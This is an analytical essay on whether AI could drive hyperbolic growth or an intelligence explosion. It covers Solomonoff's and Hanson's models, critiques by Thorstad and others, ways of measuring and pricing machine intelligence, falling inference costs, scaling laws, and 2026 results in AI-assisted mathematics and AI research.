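Chalmers separates two forms of the argument. In Good's intelligence explosion, each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last. In the "speed explosion", which Chalmers traces to Solomonoff, the machines only have to run faster. He quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once machines as capable as people do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next three doublings take one year, six months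 and three months.

The doubling times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ...), by which point speed has doubled infinitely many times. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the size already reached. In exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same, so every doubling takes equally long. In Yudkowsky's example, speed after t years is 1 ÷ (1 − t/4) times its starting value.

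| Years | Exponential: doubles every two years | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 40 |
| 3.99 | 4.0 | 400 |
| 4 | 4 | Infinite |

The two columns are almost the same for the first two years. They would be hard to tell apart using noisy data from that period, which is one reason early signs of faster AI research do not settle the matter.

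Solomonoff's own model is more detailed. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Machines join the community as fast as money buys them, so dc/dt = Rx, where R is the rate of spending. Computing power per dollar improves in proportion to the number of researchers, so d(ln x)/dt = Ac, where Solomonoff sets A so that a community of the original size doubles x every four years. Together these give

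dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The c² term makes the growth hyperbolic, which means c becomes infinite in a finite time. Solomonoff found that this takes 4.6 years if the budget, R, is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff expected that by about 2025 it would cost $100 million to build ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain, enough to match all the creative computer scientists of his day. Under his equations, spending another $10 million a year would make this community infinitely large 11 years later. He did not believe this result, writing that infinities in science usually show that the equations have stopped being valid, and settled for a community at least 100 times as large. He suggested that even this would be like receiving relativity, aeroplanes,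 nuclear weapons, lasers and computers within a single year.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects to the growth assumption in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but holds that a claim as strong as sustained hyperbolic growth needs very strong evidence. In one such model, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

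Thorstad's best example is a failed forecast. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population growth and found that the curve reached infinity in 2026. Their title gave the date as Friday 13 November. That day has passed, and the world has about eight billion people. Population growth had been accelerating when they wrote, but the acceleration did not last.

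Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the same of AI:

- Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- A single slow step can hold back the whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm become instantaneous and the rest stay as they were, it runs only ten times as fast.
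- Chip makers are running into physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady, linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and the prediction of protein structures.

Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's case for continued acceleration. Chalmers holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's argument depends on something like this, because machines could keep improving forever and still improve only a little in total. If the first gain is 10% and each later one is half the size of the last, the total never exceeds 22%. Chalmers's evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person but helped to produce the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning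 of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made.

The fact that ideas get harder to find does not settle the question, because the feedback argument also predicts that research effort will grow. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability doubles the research effort, and each doubling needs m times as much effort as the last. Each doubling then takes m/2 times as long as the last. If m is 3, progress slows. If m is 2, growth is exponential. If m is 1.5, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last and growth is hyperbolic, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise showed that diminishing returns do not rule out hyperbolic growth.

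One of Thorstad's own figures gives a rough value for m. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Each of these roughly 21 doublings therefore took about 14% more effort than the last, so m was about 1.14. If chips had been doing the research themselves, and doubling the transistors had doubled the useful research, each doubling would have taken less time than the one before.

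Both conditions are demanding. Doubling the number of copies may not double the useful research if the copies share errors, and new chip factories take years to build no matter how many researchers there are. Genewein and colleagues think the automation of AI research is only just beginning. They expect frictions to eventually flatten the curve into an S-shape, but say nobody knows at what point.

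Thorstad's objection is strongest against the idea of machines thousands of times more intelligent than people. AGI could be a different kind of technology without being nearly that intelligent. Solomonoff's hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings, and a feedback loop could produce that many before dying out. Thorstad says he is not arguing against weaker economic versions of the claim, which he thinks deserve serious consideration.

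### Has growth changed order before?

Economic growth has varied greatly over the long run, although the steady 2% growth of the past 150 years makes a sudden change look implausible. According to Open Philanthropy, the world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, but the earliest doublings must have taken thousands of years.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fitted curves to estimates of world output going back two million years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he describes this history as three periods of exponential growth, each more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. The table gives the results of his preferred model, with the rate for the next period extrapolated from the earlier jumps.

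| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 | 144 times |
| Next mode, if there is one | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Probably this century | 150 to 250 times |

The model dates industry so late because it treats the Industrial Revolution as a slow transition that was still going on. When Hanson wrote, world output was doubling about every 15 years.

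Hanson also suggests how one mode gives way to another. Some part of the economy often grows much faster than the whole, but almost always slows down when it runs short of customers or resources. Very rarely, it changes the rest of the economy enough that everything speeds up to match. Science may have done this. The number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years in 1750, when world output took about a century to double. AI compute is also growing far faster than the economy, but so did many industries that later slowed down.

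A doubling every two weeks would multiply output about 67 million times in one year. Hanson admits this sounds fantastic, but argues that forecasts of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand. The conclusion would also hold if growth were much slower, because output that doubled every two years would still grow by 41% a year, well above the usual threshold for explosive growth.

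The main weakness is that history contains only two such transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson gets a third by including the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, but he concedes that brain size is not a measure of output. Two or three cases cannot show that there will be another, let alone how fast it would be. His dates are especially weak, because if industry had lasted through as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next mode would already have begun, in 1976 or 1996.

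The early data are also poor. Nobody recorded output before modern times, so the estimates come mostly from guesses about population. In the online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, one participant who had built a mathematical model of this history doubted that the mathematics gave more insight than ordinary debate. Others see a single acceleration that lasted until the 20th century, rather than separate modes. On that reading, the Industrial Revolution was part of a longer curve and not a change of kind. But when Hanson tested a hyperbolic curve, its average error was 10%, against 1.7% for his own model.

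Growth since the 1970s fits neither model. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post based on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, shows world output doubling in the 15 years up to 1975, in the 20 years up to 1995, and more slowly since. In Hanson's model, growth should have been speeding up toward a doubling every six years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent slowdown. But the long record shows that a growth rate can hold for far more than 150 years and still change, so the steady 2% is weaker evidence against a new mode than it first appears.

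Vinge offers a precedent from evolution rather than economics. Animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can try out ideas in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argues that machines that ran such trials faster still would bring a change as great as the one from animals to humans. This is only one case, but it fits the claim about AGI more closely than farming or steam does, because the first farmers and factory owners had the same kind of mind as the foragers before them.

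## Can intelligence be measured and priced like a product?

Anyone who says that AGI would let firms manufacture intelligence needs a way to measure it, as power companies measure electricity in kilowatt-hours. So does anyone who talks about ten billion copies of a model or a doubling of research effort. The candidates are tokens, benchmark scores, hours of human work, and a mathematical definition of intelligence.

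### The units on offer

Tokens are the easiest to count, because AI companies bill for them, but they measure the length of a text rather than its value. If one model answers a question in 200 tokens and another uses 20,000 to reach the same answer, the second has produced a hundred times as many tokens for the same result. Tokens from different models are also not interchangeable in the way that kilowatt-hours from different power stations are. A small model's tokens may be useless for a job that a larger model can do.

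A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. GPQA Diamond, the benchmark that researchers studying AI prices use most, has doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Scores capture quality, but they have no natural scale. Going from 85% to 95% may take a much larger improvement than going from 50% to 60%, and once a model gets everything right, its score can't reflect further progress. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on real tasks from its own office for a November 2026 report listed in its *Publications*. None of them, including the two that led its index of benchmark results, met the standard it sets for employees.

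Hours of human work are closer to what an employer buys. Researchers time skilled people on a task and credit a model that completes it with the same number of hours. But the ratio of machine time to human time differs from task to task. A model can take minutes to translate a novel that would take a person months, and then fail to fill out a form that takes a person ten minutes.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, convert AI chips into an equivalent workforce by counting working hours. They estimate that two years' production of chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Those agents could easily run for more hours than all US knowledge workers now work. But an agent may not do an hour's worth of work in every hour it runs, and the estimated number of agents varies more than tenfold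 with the choice of model.

The most general unit comes from Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum defines intelligence as an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, weighted towards simple ones. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected score on task μ, between 0 and 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves a task's weight, so a task with a 10-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth.

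The definition favours no particular subject and applies to any machine. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, take the theory built on it as a description of the endpoint of machine intelligence. But nobody could price intelligence in these units. No general method can find the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate the weights, which also depend on the programming language. The weights have little to do with what a task is worth in money, either. A full description of how to prepare an American tax return would include much of the tax code, which runs to millions of bits, so skill at tax returns would add practically nothing to an accountant's score.

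### Is there anything to measure?

Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston because she sees AGI as an outdated scientific concept. Her comparison implies that the search for a unit of intelligence will fail. Phlogiston failed in this way. Metals get heavier when they burn, so some chemists who thought that burning metal gave off phlogiston had to suppose that phlogiston had negative weight.

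Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues object on other grounds in *How AI Fails Us* (2021). They argue that intelligence is social and relational, because people achieve most things through groups, institutions and shared tools. They therefore think it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a property of one machine and compare it with one person. A hospital's ability to treat patients, for example, cannot be measured by adding up its doctors' exam results. If they are right, counting artificial doctors would be a poor way to estimate how much more medicine a country could practise.

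François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC reasoning tests, argues that intelligence depends on its setting. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, a culture and other people. He doubted that a human brain placed in an octopus would survive more than a few days on the sea floor.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) treats intelligence as measurable. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills, over a stated range of tasks and allowing for what the system knew at the start. By this standard, a program that learns chess from a hundred games is more intelligent than an equally strong one that needed a hundred million. But someone who only wants a good chess move would pay the same for either program.

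The best reply to all three objections is that setting a price requires only a fixed task, not a theory of intelligence. A law firm that wants to check 10,000 contracts for a missing clause can specify an acceptable error rate and compare what the job costs this year with what it cost last year, without deciding whether the machine understands contracts.

The reply has a limit, because prices for separate tasks do not add up to a price for intelligence. Suppose a firm spends $50 on translation and $50 on contract review, and the price of translation then falls to a hundredth of what it was and the price of review falls by half. The same work now costs $25.50, about a quarter of what it did. A firm that bought only translation would pay a hundredth of its old bill, and one that bought only review would pay half. Each figure is correct for that firm's mix of tasks, so none of them measures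 the fall in the price of intelligence in general.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence on whether benchmark scores reflect a single underlying quantity. Zhu combined 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability number for each of 782 models. Ten of the benchmarks link older models to newer ones, and pairs of these ten typically ranked models in a fairly similar order (the median correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order). So models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. But when Zhu examined answers to individual questions, skill at chess puzzles had almost no relation to the general number, with a correlation of 0.10. Zhu concludes that the data do not settle whether capability has one dimension or several.

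Six of the ten linking benchmarks also showed signs that models might have seen the questions in training. Zhu recalculated everything without them. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between old and new, but the distances between models changed more. By one method, the estimated fall in prices shrank from 59% a year to 32%. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but they are a poor basis for saying that it is ten times as intelligent.

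### Growth in effective compute

Compute is easier to measure than intelligence, and forecasts of machine thinking usually start from it. Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends:

- **Hardware.** The computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades.
- **Investment.** Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the last decade.
- **Algorithms.** The computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year.

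Together these give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to ten. The estimate for algorithms comes partly from image recognition, where researchers tracked how much computation it took to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 program. Other estimates of algorithmic progress in recent models run as high as six times a year, which would double the total.

The first two factors multiply to 3.75, but recent figures for hardware are a little lower. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. This 2.5 already includes the improvement in chips, so multiplying it by 1.5 would count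 that improvement twice.

Small differences in annual growth become large over a decade. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in the latest year. If that rate continued and algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 7.8 times a year, or about 830 million times in ten years. At the usual tenfold annual rate, it would grow ten billion times.

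The algorithmic factor is by far the least certain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives one estimate of 3.22 times a year, based on the price of running models, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. If the other two factors stay at 1.5 and 2.5, the low end implies that effective compute grows about 40 million times in a decade, and the high end about 100 trillion times. These results differ by a factor of more than two million, and any forecast of the number of artificial workers based on them will carry that uncertainty.

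Effective compute also depends on benchmarks, because researchers can only measure an algorithm's efficiency on a particular task. A method that helps with mathematics questions may do nothing for legal drafting. "Ten times the effective compute" therefore describes a typical improvement on the tasks researchers chose to test, and could be quite wrong for a particular job.

### How fast prices have fallen

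Investment increases the amount of machine thinking, but the price per unit falls because of better chips, better algorithms and competition between sellers. Researchers have measured the combined effect of these three by tracking the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. Altman makes this kind of claim when he says the cost falls tenfold each year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, recovered old price lists from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, including the hidden ones it spent on reasoning, to get the cost of running the whole test. This avoids the problem with tokens as a unit, because a cheap but long-winded model gets the bill it deserves. They then fitted the equation

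log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t,

where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near the top, so that a rise from 85% to 95% counts about three times as much as one from 50% to 60%. The number of interest is β₂, the yearly change in the logarithm of the price for a fixed score. If it is −2, the price falls by a factor of e², or about 7.4, each year.

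Their main result is that the price of a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year. They counted only models worth buying, leaving out any that an earlier model beat on both score and price. When they included every model, the price fell almost half as fast. GPQA Diamond had the most data, with 93 models, and the programming test had the least, with 19.

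To estimate how much of the fall in price came from better technology, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained file. Any company can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After allowing for cheaper chips, they found that prices still fell by a factor of about three each year, which they attribute to better algorithms. This estimate is one source of the factor of three in Genewein and colleagues' calculation.

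*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026, with Luke Emberson) reports a faster fall of about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the price after a year is about 8% of what it was (0.53⁴), a thirteenfold fall. Roodman and Emberson used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. For each score, they looked for the cheapest way to reach it on each date, considering different models and different limits on how long each model could reason.

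Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example. In early 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. The price fell much faster than thirteenfold a year because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at a rate of about 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until its competitors catch up.

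By one calculation, AI has become cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries, and 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century to 1973. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that the AI figures start in 2023, with earlier ones estimated, while the figures for computing stop in 2001. The fall was also uneven. The cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

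Zhu's estimate is much lower. Zhu ran a regression on the list prices of models across the whole market, rather than following the cheapest model that reaches a given score. The price of constant capability fell by an estimated 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

| Study | What it holds constant | Period | Yearly fall in price |
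|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier study | Score on one of six benchmarks, priced per token | Three years | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, priced by the cost of the whole test | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman | Benchmark score, by the cheapest method | Since 2023 | 13 times |
| Zhu | Estimated capability, at list price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |

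Part of the gap between Zhu's estimate and the others comes from the difference between typical and best prices. A shopper who switches models every few months will see prices fall faster than a customer who stays with one supplier. But even when Zhu looked only at the cheapest of the more capable models, the price fell by a factor of only 2.3 a year, so the choice of period and performance level must matter too.

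Zhu also shows that the decline came from companies releasing better models at about the same price. They hardly ever cut the price of an existing model. Half of the decline occurred in two months, February and September 2025, and there was no measurable fall from January to July 2026. That period is too short to show that the decline has ended, but it's a good reason not to extend any of these rates for ten years without comment.

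### The billion-dollar workload

Genewein and colleagues extend a low rate of progress over ten years. They leave out investment and multiply only the yearly gains in hardware (1.5) and algorithms (3). They round the result, 4.5, down to a fourfold yearly fall in the cost of a fixed piece of work, then ask what would happen to a workload that needs $1 billion of computation today.

After six years, the workload's cost would have fallen by a factor of 4⁶, or 4,096, to about $244,000. It would be about $15,000 after eight years and $954 after ten. The table shows the cost of the same workload at other rates of decline, starting with Zhu's figure and ending with Roodman's. The slower rates are the more cautious assumptions.

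| Yearly fall | Cost after six years | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | About $41 million | About $5 million |
| 4 times | $244,000 | $954 |
| 5 times | $64,000 | $102 |
| 10 times | $1,000 | 10 cents |
| 13 times | $207 | Less than 1 cent |

A fourfold fall each year is slower than most of the measured rates, but it may be less conservative than it looks. Roodman and Bye found that the fall slows to a factor of 4.7 a year once a level of performance is two years old. If the fall kept slowing, the yearly factor would soon drop below four and stay there for most of the decade.

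Genewein and colleagues expect cheap, widely available AI to lead to standard products and interchangeable suppliers, until the thinking that today's models can do becomes a commodity. They call this "Cognitive Industrialization" and compare it to the mechanization of physical work. They ask readers to imagine that almost anyone could, for a few dollars, commission work on the scale of recent showpieces. One was the conversion of Bun, a programming tool with 500,000 lines of code, from one language to another in under two weeks. Another was a search that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them.

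This could happen even if AI became no more capable, because better chips and algorithms would still make the same work cheaper. Genewein and colleagues think some degree of industrialization is highly plausible even if their figures are wrong by several orders of magnitude or the trends last only five more years.

Some of the showpieces, however, would not be worth repeating at any price. A proof needs finding only once, so a second run of the Navier–Stokes search has no value. The benefit has to come from new problems of similar difficulty, which somebody has to find. Code conversion is a better example, because thousands of companies have old software they would like to modernize if it cost less.

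Commodities also need grades. Wheat became easy to trade in 19th-century Chicago once merchants agreed on standard grades, because buyers could then accept a bushel from any farm. Buyers of machine thinking have no such grades yet. Benchmark scores come closest, but Epoch AI's office test shows that a model can lead the benchmarks without doing acceptable work. Standards will probably come first for work that is easy to check, such as code with automatic tests, and much later for work such as business strategy, where a mistake may take years to show.

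Genewein and colleagues add several caveats of their own:

- People may still have to do many cognitive tasks, which would then hold back the rest.
- More advanced models might need far more compute, and a large share of useful work might need those models.
- In contests such as cyber-defence, cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use more of it.
- Companies may spend much of the new compute on AI research or on simulations that generate training data, which would leave less for customers.

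### The cost of finishing a task

The second caveat already applies to the best models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running them rose by a factor of between three and 18 a year, while the cost of reaching any fixed score on the same tests fell. The newest models were larger and reasoned for longer before answering. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run a version of o3 on ARC, Chollet's reasoning test.

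A laboratory that wants the best available answer to a science question may pay several times more each year, even though an answer that meets last year's standard costs several times less. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the GPQA Diamond test constant, scores improved at about half the usual rate, so they associate roughly half of the measured progress with higher spending.

Bills also rise because models take on longer tasks, which is less worrying. Suppose that last year a model could do a job that takes a person one hour, for $3 of computation, and this year it can do a ten-hour job for $30. The bill has risen tenfold, but the cost per hour of human work has not changed. Longer tasks cannot explain what Gundlach and colleagues found, because the questions on a benchmark stay the same, but they probably explain much of the increase companies see on their invoices. Epoch AI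 notes in another article that harder tasks often need more steps, and so more inference.

Figures from 2026 on the full cost of a task conflict. The 725-fold fall on GPQA Diamond is in the cost per question, so it accounts for the number of tokens. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, similarly concludes that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year before, based on the costs per task that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured.

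Zhu tried to build a price index for completed tasks but could not establish that prices had fallen. One version of the index rose 31% a year on a logarithmic scale, another rose 79%, and a third fell 48%, and all three were compatible with no change. The main problem was that Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. The null result is therefore no evidence that tasks have stopped getting cheaper. Zhu also says it cannot test Roodman and Emberson's finding, because it covers only 14 of the 87 models on which their finding depends. An earlier version of the paper reported a result for completed tasks, which Zhu has withdrawn.

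Answers to benchmark questions are also simpler to buy than real work. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that the full price of a finished job includes failed attempts, the software around the model, and the person who approves the result. The reader predicted that this total would fall much more slowly. For example, if a model drafts a report for $2 and an editor charges $40 to check it, the job costs $42. If the model becomes thirteen times cheaper, the job costs $40.15, which saves the customer only about 4%.

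Zhu warns that subsidies and strategic pricing may also put list prices far from cost. Another reader asked how much of the decline investors were paying for by covering AI companies' losses. Some of the recent fall could reverse if investors wanted their money back. Prices have also fallen quickly for open-weight models, which are less exposed to this because dozens of firms compete to run them and few could sell below cost for long.

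### Chips and electricity

The price per answer has collapsed, but the total bill has not fallen. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Use inside the companies is growing even faster. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the work that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents at the prices an outside customer would pay. If this use doubled every month for a year, it would grow 4,096-fold, and no company could supply that growth for long.

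Supply is growing quickly, but not at that rate. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6 times. Agents also need fast memory and fast connections between chips, and new chips have improved both, so the growth in raw computing power understates the growth in agent capacity. Even so, *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A shortage might help explain why Zhu saw no decline in the first seven months of 2026, though the data are not enough to establish this.

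Memory is currently the tightest constraint on chip production. Li and Bye based their count of future agents on shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, because its supply limits how many processors manufacturers can finish. Processors also need buildings and power. Epoch AI estimates that a data center drawing a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, takes roughly two years to build, so supply cannot respond quickly to a jump in demand.

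Electricity also sets a minimum price. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy a model uses to write each token at 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours, depending on the model's size. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a million tokens use between one and 20 cents of electricity. That is a small part of the price of today's leading models, but not of the price of the cheapest ones. GPT-5.6 Luna costs 0.04 cents per science question, which would buy four watt-hours, enough for 2,000 to 40,000 tokens. If that price fell thirteenfold again, it would cover the electricity for only about 150 to 3,000 tokens, even if the chips and the building were free.

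Engineers keep reducing the energy used per token, which lowers the minimum price too. But once electricity makes up most of the price, the price can fall no faster than the energy needed for each answer. *Photons = Tokens* also argues that total consumption will keep rising, because each tenfold fall in cost increases use more than tenfold. Running models accounted for an estimated 60–70% of AI's electricity use in 2024, up from about a third the year before.

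## Does more computation buy more useful thinking?

Cheaper chips and better algorithms make machine thinking more plentiful, but a buyer also needs to know what the extra thinking will achieve. In 2026 it achieved an enormous amount in mathematics and rather little in open-ended research. Anyone with computation to spare can spend it in three ways:

- **A larger training run.** This should make every later answer better. Genewein and colleagues put the growth in computation for the largest runs at about fourfold a year over the last decade.
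- **Longer reasoning.** The model works through a problem step by step, tries alternatives and checks itself before it answers.
- **More agents in parallel.** Many copies of a model work at once, either on separate parts of a job or on rival approaches to the same problem.

Genewein and colleagues do not settle how much ability would rise with more computation. It might rise logarithmically, as in Altman's rule, so that each doubling of computation adds the same amount of ability. It might also rise in proportion to computation, or at some rate between the two.

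### What scaling laws predict

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a language model's error falls smoothly as more computation is used to train it. The error, or "loss", measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. They found that the loss was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used in training.

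Ten times the computation therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11%. Suppose a model typically gives the right token a probability of 10%, so its loss is about 2.3. A training run with ten times the computation would raise that probability to about 13%, and one with a thousand times would raise it to about 20%. These gains are small, but developers can predict them before they spend the money. Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, with a plateau at the end, and note that the simple versions sometimes break down.

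A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over all kinds of text, but not how useful the model will be to a user. A model that gets better at guessing the next word of a news story may be no better at accounting. Even where the improvement is relevant, its value depends on the job. The table shows the chance of finishing a job that requires every step to be right, if errors are independent and the agent never corrects one.

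| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A customer with 100-step jobs would see a large improvement between the first row and the second, and very little between the second and the third. A customer with 1,000-step jobs would see the reverse, because the agent becomes reliable for them only in the third row. The same smooth fall in error can therefore seem like a sudden breakthrough to one firm and like stagnation to another. The table understates how reliable real agents are, because they catch some of their own mistakes.

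### The mathematics results

The largest public example of using parallel agents is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Live Science's article *"Why would you ruin your career?"* reported that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, which is equivalent to one agent running nonstop for about a century. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started from a human idea, and the result is better evidence that they can carry out a long proof than that they can think of one.

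The following month's results do not depend on that dispute. On October 6 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. The average result took about three hours of the computation behind OpenAI's premium chatbot, and they estimate very roughly that this cost $100 to $1,000.

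The model succeeded on about 9% of the problems, or once in almost 11 attempts. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per success was about $1,100 to $11,000. That is still little money for an answer specialists had looked for and not found. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

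One of the October papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how the prime numbers are spaced. It says certain zeros of a function all lie on the centre line of a strip. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at the strip's edge. The model ruled them out in a quarter of the strip. Leech and colleagues say this took far more than three hours of computation. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Alpöge, working with Anthropic's internal models, proved the hypothesis itself six weeks later, on November 20.

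To see how unusual this period was, djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous high for a single year was four. Ranking by mentions is a good choice because it reflects what mathematicians cared about before AI arrived, and an AI company could not have picked the list to suit its model.

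Counterexamples, which need a long search and perhaps less insight, made up only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share of counterexamples, 21%, in OpenAI's October papers.

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, finds that the number of new preprints has doubled in some areas of mathematics in less than a year, but that the value of AI's contributions is difficult to measure. METR also found that the number of known security flaws in software has risen sharply, but the number that attackers are known to have exploited has grown much more slowly. The more severe categories of flaws have generally accelerated less than the milder ones. In software security, at least, counting discoveries would exaggerate how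 much has changed.

### Two attempts at AI research

The best evidence on the other side comes from AI research, where agents had plenty of computation and did badly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training technique. Epoch AI chose a recently published technique that neither model had seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each model got 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and no internet access, and had to do everything from thinking of ideas to analysing the results.

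On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

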